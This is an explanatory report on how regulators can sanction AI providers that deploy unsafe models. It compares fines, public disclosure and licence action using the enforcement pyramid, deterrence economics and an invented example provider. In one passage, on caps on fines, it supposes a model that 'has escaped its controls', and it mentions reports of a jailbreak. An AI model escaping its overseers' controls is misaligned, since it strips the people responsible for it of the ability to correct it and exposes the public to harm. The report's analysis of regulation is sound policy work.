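# Graduated sanctions and fines for unsafe AI deployment

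## The sanctions and what each is meant to do

Regulators can enforce safety rules by fining a company, publishing what it did, or limiting what it may sell and operate. They have used all these sanctions for decades on factories, banks and nursing homes, and some now hold similar powers over artificial intelligence. Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that since 2 August 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive body, has been able to evaluate AI models, restrict their access to the European market and fine the companies behind them up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million.

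Suppose a very large AI company deploys a model it should have held back, because its own tests had found a dangerous ability and the safeguards were not ready. The model is now on sale, and millions of people use it. The regulator has to choose among several responses.

In September 2026 the Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released its latest models without the risk assessments it had committed to publish, including assessments of "loss of control" dangers. If so, OpenAI may have broken California's AI safety law, according to *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026). This is a private group's allegation, not a finding by the state. In the same month a journalist asked the European Commission about incidents involving OpenAI's agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks on their own. The Commission's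 spokesman, Thomas Regnier, replied that in extreme cases it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models", according to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026), which took the statement from the news agency AFP.

Under European law, the company that develops an AI model or system and puts it on the market is the provider, and the organisation that uses it is the deployer. The company in the opening case is a provider.

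### Fines, disclosure and licence action

A fine is money that a company must pay for breaking a rule. *Weak Enforcement and Low Compliance in PCI DSS* (Park and Hastings, 2025) notes that the largest fine under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, was €1.2 billion, against Meta. Legislators cap fines in different ways. HIPAA, the US law that protects health data, limits civil penalties to $2.1 million a year for each category of violation, whatever the size of the organisation. A turnover-based fine has a maximum set as a percentage of the firm's annual revenue, so the maximum rises with revenue. For severe violations of the GDPR, it is 4% of worldwide turnover or €20 million, whichever is higher. Regulators can set fines well below these maximums.

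Public disclosure, as a sanction, means that a regulator publishes a named firm's violation or compliance status. The US Department of Health and Human Services, for example, may publish its enforcement actions under HIPAA. "Disclosure" can also refer to a company's legal duty to publish information about itself, such as a risk assessment, or to accusations published by journalists and campaigners, such as the Midas Project. Neither is public disclosure in the sense used here, because in neither case does a public authority name a firm in response to what it did.

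Licence action covers any restriction, suspension or withdrawal of permission to operate, such as a regulator taking away a nursing home's licence. Most AI models have no licence to lose, so the term also has to cover orders that keep a product off the market. On 12 June 2026, for example, the US government ordered the AI company Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two most capable models, Fable 5 (released three days earlier) and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not reliably tell foreign users from American ones in real time, so it suspended both models for everybody (The Irish Times, *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models*, 2026; Stan, *US orders Anthropic to shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, 2026).

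The Anthropic order is an imperfect example of a sanction because it did not punish a proven breach of a safety rule. The government relied on export controls and cited national security after reports of a jailbreak (a way of getting round a model's safeguards). Anthropic called the order disproportionate. The order still had the practical effect of a suspended licence, without any licensing system for AI.

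A partial restriction is a licence action that limits one part of a business, such as its growth, a single feature or its new releases, and leaves the rest running. On 11 November 2026 the California Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, from operating or testing its cars on the state's freeways. Three of its cars had driven into a construction closure on Route 101, and another had appeared to try to get around a highway patrol traffic break. The department called the freeway operations an "imminent hazard to public safety", and the ban will last until Waymo demonstrates an effective correction, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’: California DMV Restricts Waymo Freeway Operations* (2026). Rides on city streets could continue. The department added the freeway restriction to Waymo's existing permit, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned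 From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. The order applies only in California, but Waymo stopped freeway rides in every market where it had offered them.

### Deterrence, incapacitation and persuasion

These sanctions prevent harm in different ways. In *Improving Regulatory Compliance*, a paper for the OECD, Braithwaite (1993) distinguishes deterrence, incapacitation and persuasion by how each can fail, and begins with examples from drug enforcement. If a convicted dealer is willing to spend a year in prison for a business worth millions, the sentence has failed to deter. If the dealer keeps running the business from the cell, and even finds new customers among the inmates, prison has failed to incapacitate. If a long sentence for a marijuana user only makes other users resentful, enforcement has failed to persuade anyone that the drug is harmful.

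Deterrence means preventing violations by making them unprofitable. It works only if the firm expects the penalty and weighs it against the profit from breaking the rule. In the opening case, the firm either decided the violation was worth it or never made the comparison. A penalty now cannot undo the launch, but it can change what this company, and others watching it, decide about the next model.

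Incapacitation prevents harm by making the violator unable to continue. In Braithwaite's example, a regulator withdraws a nursing home's licence, which stops the home from further harming its residents whether the owner is greedy, stubborn or incompetent. An order to take an unsafe model offline works the same way. It protects people as soon as the company complies, even if the company never accepts that it did anything wrong.

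Persuasion is for firms that are willing to comply or could become willing. Some violations happen because a firm overlooked or misread the rule, or because its managers were busy with something else. Braithwaite observes that inspectors spend much of their time explaining why a rule exists and reminding managers of what they already know they should do. A polite letter is among the most widely used enforcement techniques and, by Braithwaite's account, one of the most effective, though its effect varies by country. In Japan, a regulator's written concern can cause executives deep shame, while an American firm may treat the same letter as routine or ignore it. For an AI provider, persuasion might be a meeting where officials explain why the test results called for a delay and ask the company to withdraw the model voluntarily.

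One sanction can work in more than one of these ways, as the table sets out.

| Sanction | Deterrence | Incapacitation | Persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine | The firm loses money | None while the firm can pay; the model stays on sale | Marks the conduct as wrong |
| Public disclosure | The firm may lose customers, investors or staff | None | Managers may come to see the conduct as wrong |
| Partial restriction | The firm loses revenue from the restricted part | Stops the restricted activity only | Gives the firm a reason to show that it has fixed the fault |
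| Suspension or withdrawal | The firm loses all revenue from the product | Stops the product | Little, unless the firm can earn its permission back |

Disclosure is listed under persuasion, though most people think of bad publicity as a threat. In *Responsive Regulation*, Ayres and Braithwaite (1992) value it less as a threat than as moral education, because it shapes what people in business come to regard as wrong.

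The differences between sanctions matter most when the danger is still present. If the model in the opening case can do serious damage next week, a fine does not reduce that danger unless the company chooses to act. If the danger has passed because the company has already withdrawn the model, there is nothing left for a suspension to stop, and the remaining aim is to discourage a repeat.

### The order of sanctions in the enforcement pyramid

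A regulator with several sanctions also has to decide when to use each. The best-known answer comes from responsive regulation, the theory that a regulator should match its response to how the firm behaves, starting with persuasion and escalating if persuasion fails. The legal scholar Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite set it out in their 1992 book and drew it as an enforcement pyramid, a ladder of sanctions with mild ones at the base and severe ones at the top. From the bottom, their example has six rungs:

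1. Persuasion. Officials try to coax the firm into compliance. An AI regulator would explain its concern and ask the provider to hold the model back.
2. Warning letter. The regulator puts the violation on record and states what will follow if the firm does not correct it.
3. Civil penalty. The firm must pay money, without a criminal trial.
4. Criminal penalty. Prosecutors take the firm, or individual managers, to a criminal court, where a conviction can bring a fine and, for a person, prison.
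5. Licence suspension. The regulator shuts the plant or suspends the licence for a time. The equivalent for an AI provider is an order to take the model offline until it meets stated conditions.
6. Licence revocation. The firm loses its permission for good.

The width of each layer of the pyramid represents the share of enforcement activity at that level, so most cases begin and end with persuasion and very few reach the top. The regulator moves up a layer when the one below fails, sending a letter if talking does not work and imposing a penalty if the firm ignores the letter. Braithwaite describes this as a presumption in favour of trying the lower strategies until they fail. Parker (2021) points out in *From Responsive Regulation to Ecological Compliance* that the regulator should come back down when the firm starts to cooperate. This approach is meant to produce more compliance than a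 single heavy penalty would.

Ayres and Braithwaite offered these rungs as an example. They cared about the pyramid's form and thought its content should vary by field. In their view, this version might suit workplace safety, the environment or nursing homes, but not banking. Later writers have changed the lower rungs. Gunningham and Sinclair (2017), in *Regulatory Theory*, add an administrative notice between the warning letter and the civil penalty, and Parker adds a layer for negotiation and settlement. All three versions keep loss of the licence at the top, above every civil or criminal fine.

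Neither public disclosure nor partial restrictions have their own rung in the 1992 example. Partial restrictions belong with licence action, near the fifth rung, but they can be far milder than a full suspension, and a regulator can escalate in steps using restrictions alone. California had already imposed restrictions and corrective actions on Waymo after similar incidents in May 2026, and the freeway ban came when the incidents recurred.

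A regulator that used disclosure and licence action before fines would therefore be reordering Ayres and Braithwaite's pyramid. It would add disclosure as a new level below the civil penalty and move down licence action, which they reserved for firms that had resisted everything else. This would be a modest change if the regulator only barred one feature of a model temporarily, but a full suspension before any fine would reverse the order of the pyramid's upper half.

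Which sanction better deters a very large AI company is a separate question from which one the regulator should use first, though people often argue as if answering one settled the other. Suspension might deter more strongly than any fine and still belong near the top of the ladder, because it also hurts customers who did nothing wrong. Disclosure might come early because it is quick and cheap, even if it deters only weakly. Park and Hastings recommend non-monetary penalties such as public disclosure over higher fines for the payment-card industry's security standard, but that recommendation doesn't settle the order in which a regulator should use sanctions.

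The two questions also require different facts. Comparing deterrence requires knowing how much the firm would lose from each sanction and how likely it thinks each sanction is. The choice of order also depends on how urgent the danger is, how sure the regulator is of its case, and whether it can reverse a mistake. A regulator can repay a fine or lift a suspension, but the company will not get back the sales it lost in the meantime. It can correct a published accusation, but people who read the accusation may never see the correction.

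### The example provider

This report compares fines with licence action using an invented firm, the example provider, which has an annual turnover of €40 billion. It earns 20% of that, or €8 billion, in the EU. If its EU sales stop, it loses profit equal to half that EU revenue, or €4 billion over a full year.

The figure of one half is an assumption based on how AI providers spend their money, and a company's real figure could be higher or lower. When one market closes, the firm no longer pays for the computing power it used to serve customers there, but it has already paid to train the model, and its research staff cost as much as before. Much of the lost revenue therefore comes out of profit.

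Worldwide turnover sets the ceiling of a turnover-based fine, so at 3% the example provider faces at most €1.2 billion, which equals Meta's fine only by coincidence. The EU share determines how much of the business a European order can reach. The profit share makes it possible to express a suspension of any length in euros and compare it with the fine.

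## How the enforcement pyramid works and whether escalation raises compliance

Supporters of the enforcement pyramid expect it to produce more compliance than constant leniency or constant severity would. It may not, because a firm that knows the first response to a violation will be a conversation has a reason to break the rule until then.

### Tit-for-tat as a repeated game

*Cooperation, Deterrence, and the Ecology of Regulatory Enforcement* (Scholz, 1984) explains why a purely selfish firm might still comply, treating enforcement as a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, each player does better by exploiting the other, whatever the other does, but if both do so, they end up worse off than if both had cooperated. The firm can comply or evade. The regulator can be flexible, overlooking trivial breaches and accepting any sensible solution, or strict, enforcing the letter of the rule.

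Scholz took two of the four possible outcomes from air-pollution disputes in California. In one district, a firm and the regulator agreed on a change to production that cut emissions more than the legally required equipment would have, and at lower cost. In another, a long legal battle delayed the firm's modernisation and ended with the smallest device the law allowed. The other two outcomes are hypothetical, and all the figures are rough annual estimates.

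| | Regulator is flexible | Regulator is strict |
|---|---|---|
| Firm complies | Firm pays $2 million; pollution falls by 100 tons | Firm pays $4 million; pollution falls by 125 tons |
| Firm evades | Firm pays $1 million; pollution falls by 50 tons | Firm pays $3 million; pollution falls by 75 tons |

If the two sides meet only once, the firm saves $1 million by evading, whatever the regulator does, and the regulator gains 25 tons by being strict, whatever the firm does. So the firm evades and the regulator is strict (bottom right), although both would prefer that the firm comply and the regulator be lenient (top left).

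Repetition can change this if the regulator plays tit-for-tat. It is flexible in the first round and then copies the firm's previous move, so it is strict after the firm evades and flexible after it complies. A firm that returns to compliance pays $4 million for one round, while the regulator is still strict, and then goes back to paying $2 million.

Whether compliance pays now depends on how much the firm cares about later rounds. Let *w* be the weight it gives today to a dollar it will pay in the next round. This weight combines the ordinary discount rate with the chance that there will be a next round at all. The firm's total costs, in millions of dollars, are then:

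- always complying: 2 / (1 − *w*)
- always evading: 1 + 3*w* / (1 − *w*)
- evading and complying in turn: (1 + 4*w*) / (1 − *w*²)

At *w* = 0.5 all three strategies cost $4 million. Above 0.5, constant compliance is cheapest, and Scholz showed that the same threshold applies to a firm that has already evaded and is deciding whether to return to compliance. Scholz assumed that capital costs a typical industrial firm about 20% a year, which puts *w* at roughly 0.8. Constant compliance then costs $10 million, alternation about $11.7 million and constant evasion $13 million. But if the firm sees only an even chance of meeting the regulator again, *w* falls to 0.4, and constant evasion becomes cheaper than compliance, at $3 million against $3.3 million.

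How much the firm gains by evading also matters. Suppose evading a flexible regulator costs the firm nothing instead of $1 million. Even with a weight of 0.8, alternating is then the cheapest option, at about $8.9 million against $10 million for steady compliance. If each strict round cost the firm $2 million more, alternating would cost about $13.3 million and steady compliance would again be cheaper. Deterring a firm with more to gain from a violation therefore takes a harsher response, which a regulator with a single fixed punishment cannot give.

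Scholz also drew on a rule of thumb from Chester Bowles, who had worked in the US wartime price-control office. Bowles estimated that about 20% of firms comply with any rule, 5% always try to break it, and the other 75% comply as long as they believe the 5% will be punished. People still quote these numbers, but *Building Better Compliance* points out that they were never based on systematic research. The game does not depend on them, since it shows only that conditional compliance can be rational, not how common it is.

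### Why persuasion needs severe sanctions in reserve

Tit-for-tat gives a regulator only two options, cooperating or punishing. Braithwaite argues in *Convergence in Models of Regulatory Strategy* that a firm has less reason to cheat when the regulator has a range of sanctions than when it has only one, even a devastating one. Some regulators have no effective power except to suspend or withdraw a licence. Taking a television station off the air is so drastic that a regulator can do it only after extraordinary misconduct, so the station's managers can safely ignore the threat in ordinary cases.

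Scott's *The regulatory state and beyond* calls this a "broken pyramid", with warnings at the bottom, licence revocation at the top and nothing between them, and suggests it may be worse than having no formal sanctions at all. For the example provider, a year's suspension in the EU would cost €4 billion. But if its managers are sure no regulator would suspend it over a late risk assessment, a €20 million fine they do expect would influence them more. Ireland's Consumer Protection Act of 2007 fills the gap with compliance notices, written undertakings, prohibition orders and fixed payment notices, all of which come before prosecution.

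The severe sanctions still have to exist. In Braithwaite's account, they push cases down to the base of the pyramid, because a firm that refuses a polite request knows that each further refusal will bring a harsher response. A study of 96 Australian regulators offered some support for this by identifying a group, which Braithwaite calls "Benign Big Guns", that had enormous powers and almost never used them. The central bank could take over other banks, and oil and gas regulators could stop production on a rig at huge cost. A lawyer for a consumer group described the broadcasting regulator's approach as "regulation by raised eyebrows".

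This evidence is weaker than it may seem. Braithwaite acknowledged that the data could not show whether these regulators achieved more than others, and he called for fieldwork on how far a regulator can bluff. If a regulator never uses its powers, its enforcement record cannot show whether it is so credible that it does not need to or too close to the industry to try.

Braithwaite's theory also relies on a moral mechanism that Scholz's model leaves out. Executives care about obeying the law as well as about profit, and a regulator that punishes first may turn willing firms into resentful ones that look for loopholes. Starting with dialogue is supposed to prevent this because, as Parker explains, firms are more likely to accept later coercion as legitimate if the regulator tried to talk first. Escalation should therefore improve attitudes as well as behaviour, and researchers can test for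 each separately.

### Harrington's model: stricter treatment when the law caps fines

Legislators often cap fines, which seems to limit deterrence. Yet *Regulatory dealing* notes that firms often comply with US environmental rules even though the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) rarely pursues the violations it observes, and the expected penalty for a violator it does pursue is small compared with the cost of compliance.

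The economist Winston Harrington offered an explanation in 1988. In his model, the regulator sorts firms into a lenient group, with few inspections and low fines, and a strict group, with more inspections and higher fines. It moves any firm it catches violating from the lenient group to the strict one. A firm in the strict group can return only if an inspection finds it in compliance, and even then only with some probability. The chance of returning to the lenient group gives the firm a reason to comply beyond avoiding the fine.

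Cason and Gangadharan (2006), in *An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement*, tested the model in a laboratory. In the lenient group, participants faced a 20% chance of inspection each round and a fine of 50 experimental dollars. In the strict group, the chance was 50% and the fine was 300. In one version, compliance cost 200 a round, more than the strict group's expected fine of 150, so anyone considering only the current round would violate.

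The calculation changes over many rounds. The game had a 90% chance of continuing after each round. The expected total costs for a participant starting in the strict group were as follows.

| Plan | 90% chance of release after a passed inspection | 10% chance of release |
|---|---|---|
| Comply in the strict group, violate in the lenient group | 877 | 1,737 |
| Always violate | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| Always comply | 2,000 | 2,000 |

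Complying in the strict group costs much less than continuing to violate when the chance of release from the group is good, even though the fine has not changed. This advantage disappears when the chance is poor, so Harrington's result depends on the chance of release as much as on punishment.

The 114 participants, all students at Purdue University, behaved roughly as the model predicts. With compliance costing 200 and a 90% chance of release, they complied 63% of the time in the strict group and 11% in the lenient one. Across versions of the game, violations increased when compliance cost more or release was less likely, though more gradually than the model predicts.

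The 11% figure points to a weakness in the scheme, which gets firms under scrutiny to comply but lets firms in good standing cheat with little consequence. Cason and Gangadharan note that adding a third group for habitual offenders, which firms could never leave, would in theory cut violations sharply. But if inspectors sometimes find violations that did not happen, every firm eventually ends up in that group. Permanent licence revocation has the same problem wherever a regulator can be wrong about the facts.

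Harrington also assumed that all firms are alike and that the regulator knows what compliance costs them. Raymond (1999), in *Enforcement leverage when penalties are restricted*, found that the result need not hold without those assumptions. *Regulatory dealing* offers a different solution to the puzzle, in which the regulator tolerates some violations in exchange for better compliance elsewhere.

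### What tests of escalation have found

The most detailed evidence on escalating penalties comes from US air pollution enforcement. When a plant commits a serious violation or offends repeatedly, the EPA can designate it a high priority violator, which brings more inspections and higher fines until it fixes its problems. A Texas oil refinery received this status in 2011 after a wrongly closed valve caused a leak of benzene and other chemicals. The next year, it was fined twice as much as before for the same kind of minor release. Its high priority status ended in 2013, after it made two investments in pollution control.

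Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer (2020), in *Escalation of Scrutiny*, estimated what this system achieves. They used seven years of records from nearly all US industrial plants in highly polluting sectors, with more than 2.3 million quarterly observations of individual plants. From the plants' decisions about when to invest in cleaner equipment, they inferred how burdensome fines, inspections and priority status were to them. They then simulated what the plants would have done under other rules. If regulators had collected the same total in fines but charged all violators alike, pollution damage would have been 164% higher. Without escalation, keeping the damage at its actual level would have required 519% more in fines.

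The working-paper version, Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer (2018), also reports that plants behaved as if priority status itself cost them as much as a $10,900 fine every quarter, perhaps because it hurt their reputation with the surrounding community. It also reports that making fines escalate more steeply would have achieved little more, so most of the benefit came from having some escalation at all.

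These results come from simulations, not from observing a regulator that abandoned escalation. The simulations assume that plants correctly anticipate how the regulator will treat them, and Blundell and colleagues lacked detailed pollution data for most of their observations. Because the study compares escalating fines with flat ones, it supports the middle of the pyramid but does not test whether persuasion should come first or licence action last.

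Evidence from the US Clean Water Act complicates the case for escalation. Shimshack and Ward (2018) found that an additional sanction deters ten times as many violations when regulators direct it at infrequent violators. This is because regulators seldom have to carry out threats against firms that seldom offend, so maintaining the threat takes few resources, and not because those firms are more sensitive to punishment. Blundell and colleagues accept part of this point. They agree that an escalating system deters first-time violators too little because it saves its heavier penalties for repeat offenders, which is a serious drawback where a first violation can do serious harm.

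Lenient treatment of one firm also affects others. Shimshack and Ward (2005) found that when a regulator fined one plant, other plants in its jurisdiction responded nearly as strongly as the fined plant. A regulator that settles a case privately loses most of that effect.

Simpson and van Rooij (2026), in *The Criminology of Regulation*, describe a review of 33 long-term studies in which a few offenders appeared responsible for a disproportionate share of detected violations. This supports treating repeat offenders more harshly. But they also describe British research on whether regulators should pay more attention to firms that have not yet offended, if they could identify likely offenders in advance.

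None of these studies examined whether firms see the regulator as responsive, or whether that perception matters. The main evidence on both questions comes from a survey of 999 large Australian businesses, conducted from mid-2004 to mid-2005, about the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC), which enforces competition and consumer law. Nielsen and Parker, in *Testing responsive regulation in regulatory enforcement*, examined how firms perceived the ACCC's reactions to the firms' conduct during investigations. They found little sign that tit-for-tat enforcement was happening. Where it did happen, they found a small amount of evidence that it improved behaviour and none that it improved attitudes. A more restorative style, centred on dialogue and repairing harm, had clearer effects on attitudes but none on behaviour.

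A second analysis of the survey is more favourable to the theory. Parker and Nielsen (2011), in *The Fels Effect*, found that firms which saw the ACCC as both strong and fair had better attitudes to the law and managed compliance better. Firms that saw it only as a threat did somewhat better, but only in compliance management. But only a minority of firms thought it was both strong and fair, and a firm's resources and management style probably mattered more than its opinion of the regulator. The survey also relied on self-reports, and firms that already take the law seriously may be more inclined to think the regulator fair.

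Braithwaite cites *What works?*, a 2016 review by Schell-Busey, Simpson, Rorie and Alper, as evidence that responsive regulation is effective. The review pooled earlier studies of what deters corporate crime. Combinations of interventions had the clearest effect, while results for single measures were weaker or mixed. This is a good reason to give regulators several sanctions, but it does not show that they should use them in any particular order, because a regulator could inspect, educate and fine at the same time.

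### Objections to the pyramid

In Scholz's game, each side learns after every round what the other did, but real regulators often do not. *Really Responsive Regulation* (Baldwin and Black, 2008) gives the example of sea fishing in England, where inspectors see only a very small proportion of landings and the quota system relies heavily on self-reported catches. Nobody knows how many violations go undetected. A regulator cannot retaliate against evasion it has not seen, and may reward a skilful evader that appears cooperative. An AI regulator that relies on a provider's own safety tests has a similar problem.

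Even when the regulator detects a violation, it may not know why it happened. Baldwin and Black argue that starting with persuasion wastes effort on firms that will not respond to it, and that many firms react more to competitors or industry culture than to any regulator. Braithwaite has since adjusted the theory. The regulator should still begin by negotiating, but then use deterrence on calculating firms and incapacitation on irrational or incompetent ones. This makes the pyramid more sensible but harder to apply, because the regulator must now judge a firm's motives and its capacity to comply, and a large company with good lawyers can make a calculated violation look like an honest mistake.

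The pyramid also depends on repeated encounters between regulator and firm, and Baldwin and Black point out that some industries have too few. They add that escalating step by step may be unworkable where the risk is catastrophic, which applies to some AI harms. De-escalating can also be difficult, since a firm that the regulator has just prosecuted may not want to cooperate with it.

Lawyers tend to object that the pyramid is unfair, because a firm that causes widespread harm and then cooperates may get off lightly, while one that commits a minor breach and disputes it faces escalation. Scott replies that regulators should publish their enforcement policies and practices so that firms can predict how the regulator will treat them. This deals with secrecy and surprise, but the pyramid would still, by design, treat firms differently depending on whether they cooperate.

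Negotiation also gives powerful firms a chance to win over the regulator. Ayres and Braithwaite proposed "tripartism" to guard against this, giving public interest groups a formal role in the bargaining so they can hold both sides to account. Critics answer that these groups may not represent the public, may act as shadow regulators, or may stall the process.

Some critics also worry about the effect on public morality. Gezelius (2019), in *Consequences of Tit-for-Tat Enforcement*, argues that the strategy is most likely to succeed where the law matches what people already think is right. Where people reject a rule or the authority behind it, or where the law assigns guilt differently from ordinary morality, an inspector's appeal to responsibility is unlikely to persuade them, and force may provoke resistance. This is a hypothesis based on theory and earlier fieldwork, not a measured loss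 of moral support. It suggests a limit on the pyramid more than a reason to abandon it, since a regulator that began with heavy penalties for an unpopular rule could expect resistance too.

The pyramid is popular despite this mixed evidence. Mascini (2013), in *Why was the enforcement pyramid so influential?*, suggests that inspectors liked it because it justified the professional discretion they wanted, and that scholars liked it because it offered a practical way to improve regulation that suited governments' preference for keeping conflicts over business out of politics. The theory may still be right, but its wide adoption is poor evidence that it works.

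### Australia's banks and the Hayne inquiry

The Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), the country's financial regulator, became the best-known example of negotiation without enough escalation. In December 2017 the government set up a royal commission, a public inquiry that can compel evidence, into misconduct in banking and financial services. Kenneth Hayne, a former High Court judge, led it. Its hearings in 2018 revealed that large financial firms had charged customers for advice they never received and had charged clients who had died. ASIC could have taken more of these firms to court, but it had often preferred to negotiate repayments to customers, issue modest infringement notices or accept enforceable undertakings, which are promises that a court can enforce.

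Hayne's final report, published in February 2019, criticised ASIC for first asking how to resolve a matter by agreement. He recommended that it first ask whether a court should decide the consequences. He thought infringement notices would rarely suit large corporations, except for purely administrative failings. He also thought ASIC should keep its enforcement staff as separate as possible from staff who dealt with the firms in other ways.

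Scholz's figures show why endless negotiation fails. If the regulator stays flexible whatever the firm does, a firm that gives the future a weight of 0.8 pays a total of $5 million by always evading, against $10 million by always complying. Responsive regulation requires escalation, and its defenders can fairly say that ASIC did too little of it. But Baldwin and Black had already listed reasons why regulators get stuck at the lower levels of the pyramid, including limited resources, fear of the political consequences and difficulty gathering enough evidence for a severe sanction. All of these make it harder to escalate against a large bank than against a small firm.

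ASIC responded by adopting "Why not litigate?" as its enforcement stance and setting up a separate Office of Enforcement in 2019. In August 2021 the government issued a new statement of expectations that emphasised economic recovery, and ASIC dropped the slogan, though it continued to take financial firms to court.

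## How fines deter and where they fail for large firms

Hayne wanted ASIC to take more financial firms to court, where the main penalty for a company is a fine. Whether a fine changes what the company does next depends on how much it stood to gain from the misconduct, how large the fine is and how likely the regulator was to catch it.

### Becker's condition

The economist Gary Becker worked out the basic relationship in 1968, and Heyes (1998), in *Making Things Stick*, applies it to firms under environmental rules. Let *b* be what a violation is worth to the firm, *F* the fine, and *p* the probability that a regulator detects and punishes the violation. A firm that breaks the rule gains *b* whatever happens and pays *F* with probability *p*, so on average it comes out ahead by *b* − *pF*. If it cares only about average profit, a fine deters it only when that figure is negative:

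*pF* > *b*, or equivalently *F* > *b* / *p*

The expected fine is the product *pF*. Suppose the example provider could gain €300 million by skipping a round of safety tests and launching a model early. A cap of 3% of turnover limits the fine to €1.2 billion.

| Probability of detection and punishment | Fine must exceed | Is €1.2 billion enough? |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | €3 billion | No |
| 0.2 | €1.5 billion | No |
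| 0.25 | €1.2 billion | Break-even |
| 0.3 | €1 billion | Yes |
| 0.5 | €600 million | Yes |

The fine has to be several times the gain because some violations are never caught. A regulator that only took back the €300 million each time it won a case would leave the firm ahead on average. Heyes notes that the EPA splits its penalties into one part that recovers the firm's gain and another that punishes. It therefore matters whether a cap on fines covers recovered profits. If a regulator could recover the €300 million outside the cap, the largest permitted fine would be just enough to make the firm break even at a probability of 0.2.

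A cap also weakens what economists call marginal deterrence. Once a firm has decided to break a rule, how far it goes depends on how much each further step adds to the penalty. If skipping one test already earns the maximum fine, skipping nine more adds nothing to the fine. Heyes adds that the penalty should leave a firm some reason to report an accident and start cleaning up. An AI provider that expects the maximum fine whatever it does has little reason to report that its model has escaped its controls.

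### Fixed caps and percentage caps

A fixed maximum fine takes a much smaller share of revenue from a large firm than from a small one. The example provider takes in about €76,000 a minute, so a €1 million fine equals about 13 minutes of its revenue. For a company with €10 million in annual turnover, the same fine equals more than five weeks of revenue.

A turnover-based cap removes this difference. With a cap of 3%, the largest fine deters any violation worth less than 3% × *p* of turnover. If *p* is 0.2, that is 0.6% of turnover, which is €240 million for the example provider and €240,000 for a firm a thousandth of its size. The cap deters both firms equally as long as the gains from violations also grow with revenue, but in AI they may not. A young company with almost no sales might gain hundreds of millions of euros in new investment by releasing a powerful model first, far more than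 3% of its turnover.

Even for a large firm, the percentage does nothing about the other half of the condition. The probability *p* is really several probabilities multiplied together. If a regulator has an even chance of discovering the skipped tests, an 80% chance of deciding to fine the company once it knows, and a 75% chance of defending the decision in court, *p* is only 0.3. Appeals can also reduce a fine without overturning it. (The next section looks at how regulators have used their powers under the GDPR.)

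Delay reduces the expected fine further. If the example provider pays the full €1.2 billion three years after launch and can earn 10% a year on its money until then, the fine is equivalent to paying about €900 million at the time of the decision. With *p* at 0.3, the expected fine is then €270 million, which no longer exceeds a gain of €300 million.

Firms can reduce both their chance of being caught and the penalty they face. Heyes explains that US pollution inspectors often had to begin their checks outside the perimeter fence, so a firm could make itself harder to inspect by buying more land around its plant. It could also set up clean, idle areas for inspectors to find, or hire lawyers to reduce the penalty. Larger fines give firms more reason to do these things. In one model that Heyes cites, higher pollution penalties can even increase pollution, because they discourage firms from reporting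 honestly. The same effect would make it even riskier for an AI regulator to rely on companies' own test results.

In Becker's condition, probability and severity are interchangeable, so raising *p* from 0.2 to 0.3 adds as much to the expected fine as raising the cap from 3% to 4.5%. Curl and Rozenshtein (2026), in *Mapping AI Policy*, cite a review of research on criminal deterrence to argue that certainty matters far more than severity in practice. They conclude that money spent on monitoring AI companies may achieve more than higher statutory penalties, and that widely publicised cases help by making punishment seem more certain. That research covers crime in general, so it is weaker evidence about corporate decisions, but the advice also holds under Becker's formula whenever *p* is low and the law limits *F*.

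### Coffee's deterrence trap

Legislators can raise a legal cap on fines, but *No Soul to Damn* (Coffee, 1981) describes a limit they cannot raise. A company cannot pay more than it has, so increasing a fine beyond that amount adds no deterrence. In Coffee's example, a corporation worth $10 million could gain $1 million from a crime. If the chance of punishment is 8%, the fine would have to exceed $12.5 million to deter the crime, which is more than the corporation could pay. Coffee calls this the deterrence trap. The threat of prison might still deter an individual in the same position, but a corporation cannot be imprisoned.

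The more easily firms can hide violations, the more often the fine needed to deter them will exceed what they can pay. Coffee thought economists had been misled by studying price-fixing, which involves many companies and tends to come out when one of them talks or a new competitor arrives. Safety violations usually involve only one firm. The people responsible may see them as judgement calls rather than violations, and prosecutors then struggle to prove intent. A decision to cut short an AI model's safety tests fits this description closely.

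The example provider is not in the trap. It could probably pay the €1.5 billion fine needed to offset its €300 million gain when the probability of being fined is 0.2, and only the statutory cap prevents the regulator from imposing it. For very large firms, then, the usual obstacle to an adequate fine is the political choice to cap it. Smaller AI developers may be unable to pay an adequate fine, especially if their products could do far more damage than the company is worth.

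### Judgment-proof firms and catastrophic harm

Economists call a firm judgment-proof if it could not pay in full for the harm it might cause. Shavell (1986) showed in *The Judgment Proof Problem* how this distorts the firm's decisions. Someone with $30,000 who causes $100,000 of damage can lose only $30,000, so they will treat the damage as a $30,000 loss when deciding how careful to be. In Shavell's model, a firm that must pay for any harm it causes takes more care as its assets grow, and a firm with too few assets takes none.

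If an AI start-up with €2 billion in assets releases a model with a 1% chance of causing €100 billion of damage, the expected harm is €1 billion. The start-up can lose only its assets, so its own expected loss is €20 million. An extra safeguard costing €50 million that halved the risk would reduce the expected harm to the public by €500 million but save the company only €10 million, so a company that considered only its own costs would not buy it. Such a company may also release a model that nobody should release at all, because it ignores most of the damage.

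The start-up's decision depends partly on the legal rule. Under strict liability, a firm pays for any harm it causes, however careful it was, while under a negligence rule it pays only if it failed to take proper care. Taking care under a negligence rule therefore removes the whole expected loss of €20 million instead of half of it. The start-up would then buy a safeguard costing €15 million, which it would refuse under strict liability, but still not the one costing €50 million.

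A regulator can also fine a firm for leaving out a required safeguard without waiting for a disaster. If inspectors have an even chance of catching and punishing the omission, a fine of just over €100 million makes the €50 million safeguard worth buying, and the start-up can afford that fine. But if its turnover is €500 million, a cap of 3% of turnover limits the fine to €15 million, which is far too little. Shavell points out two limits to safety rules of this kind. The regulator must know which precautions to require, and a firm that has taken them still does not pay for the remaining risk, so it may do too much of the dangerous activity.

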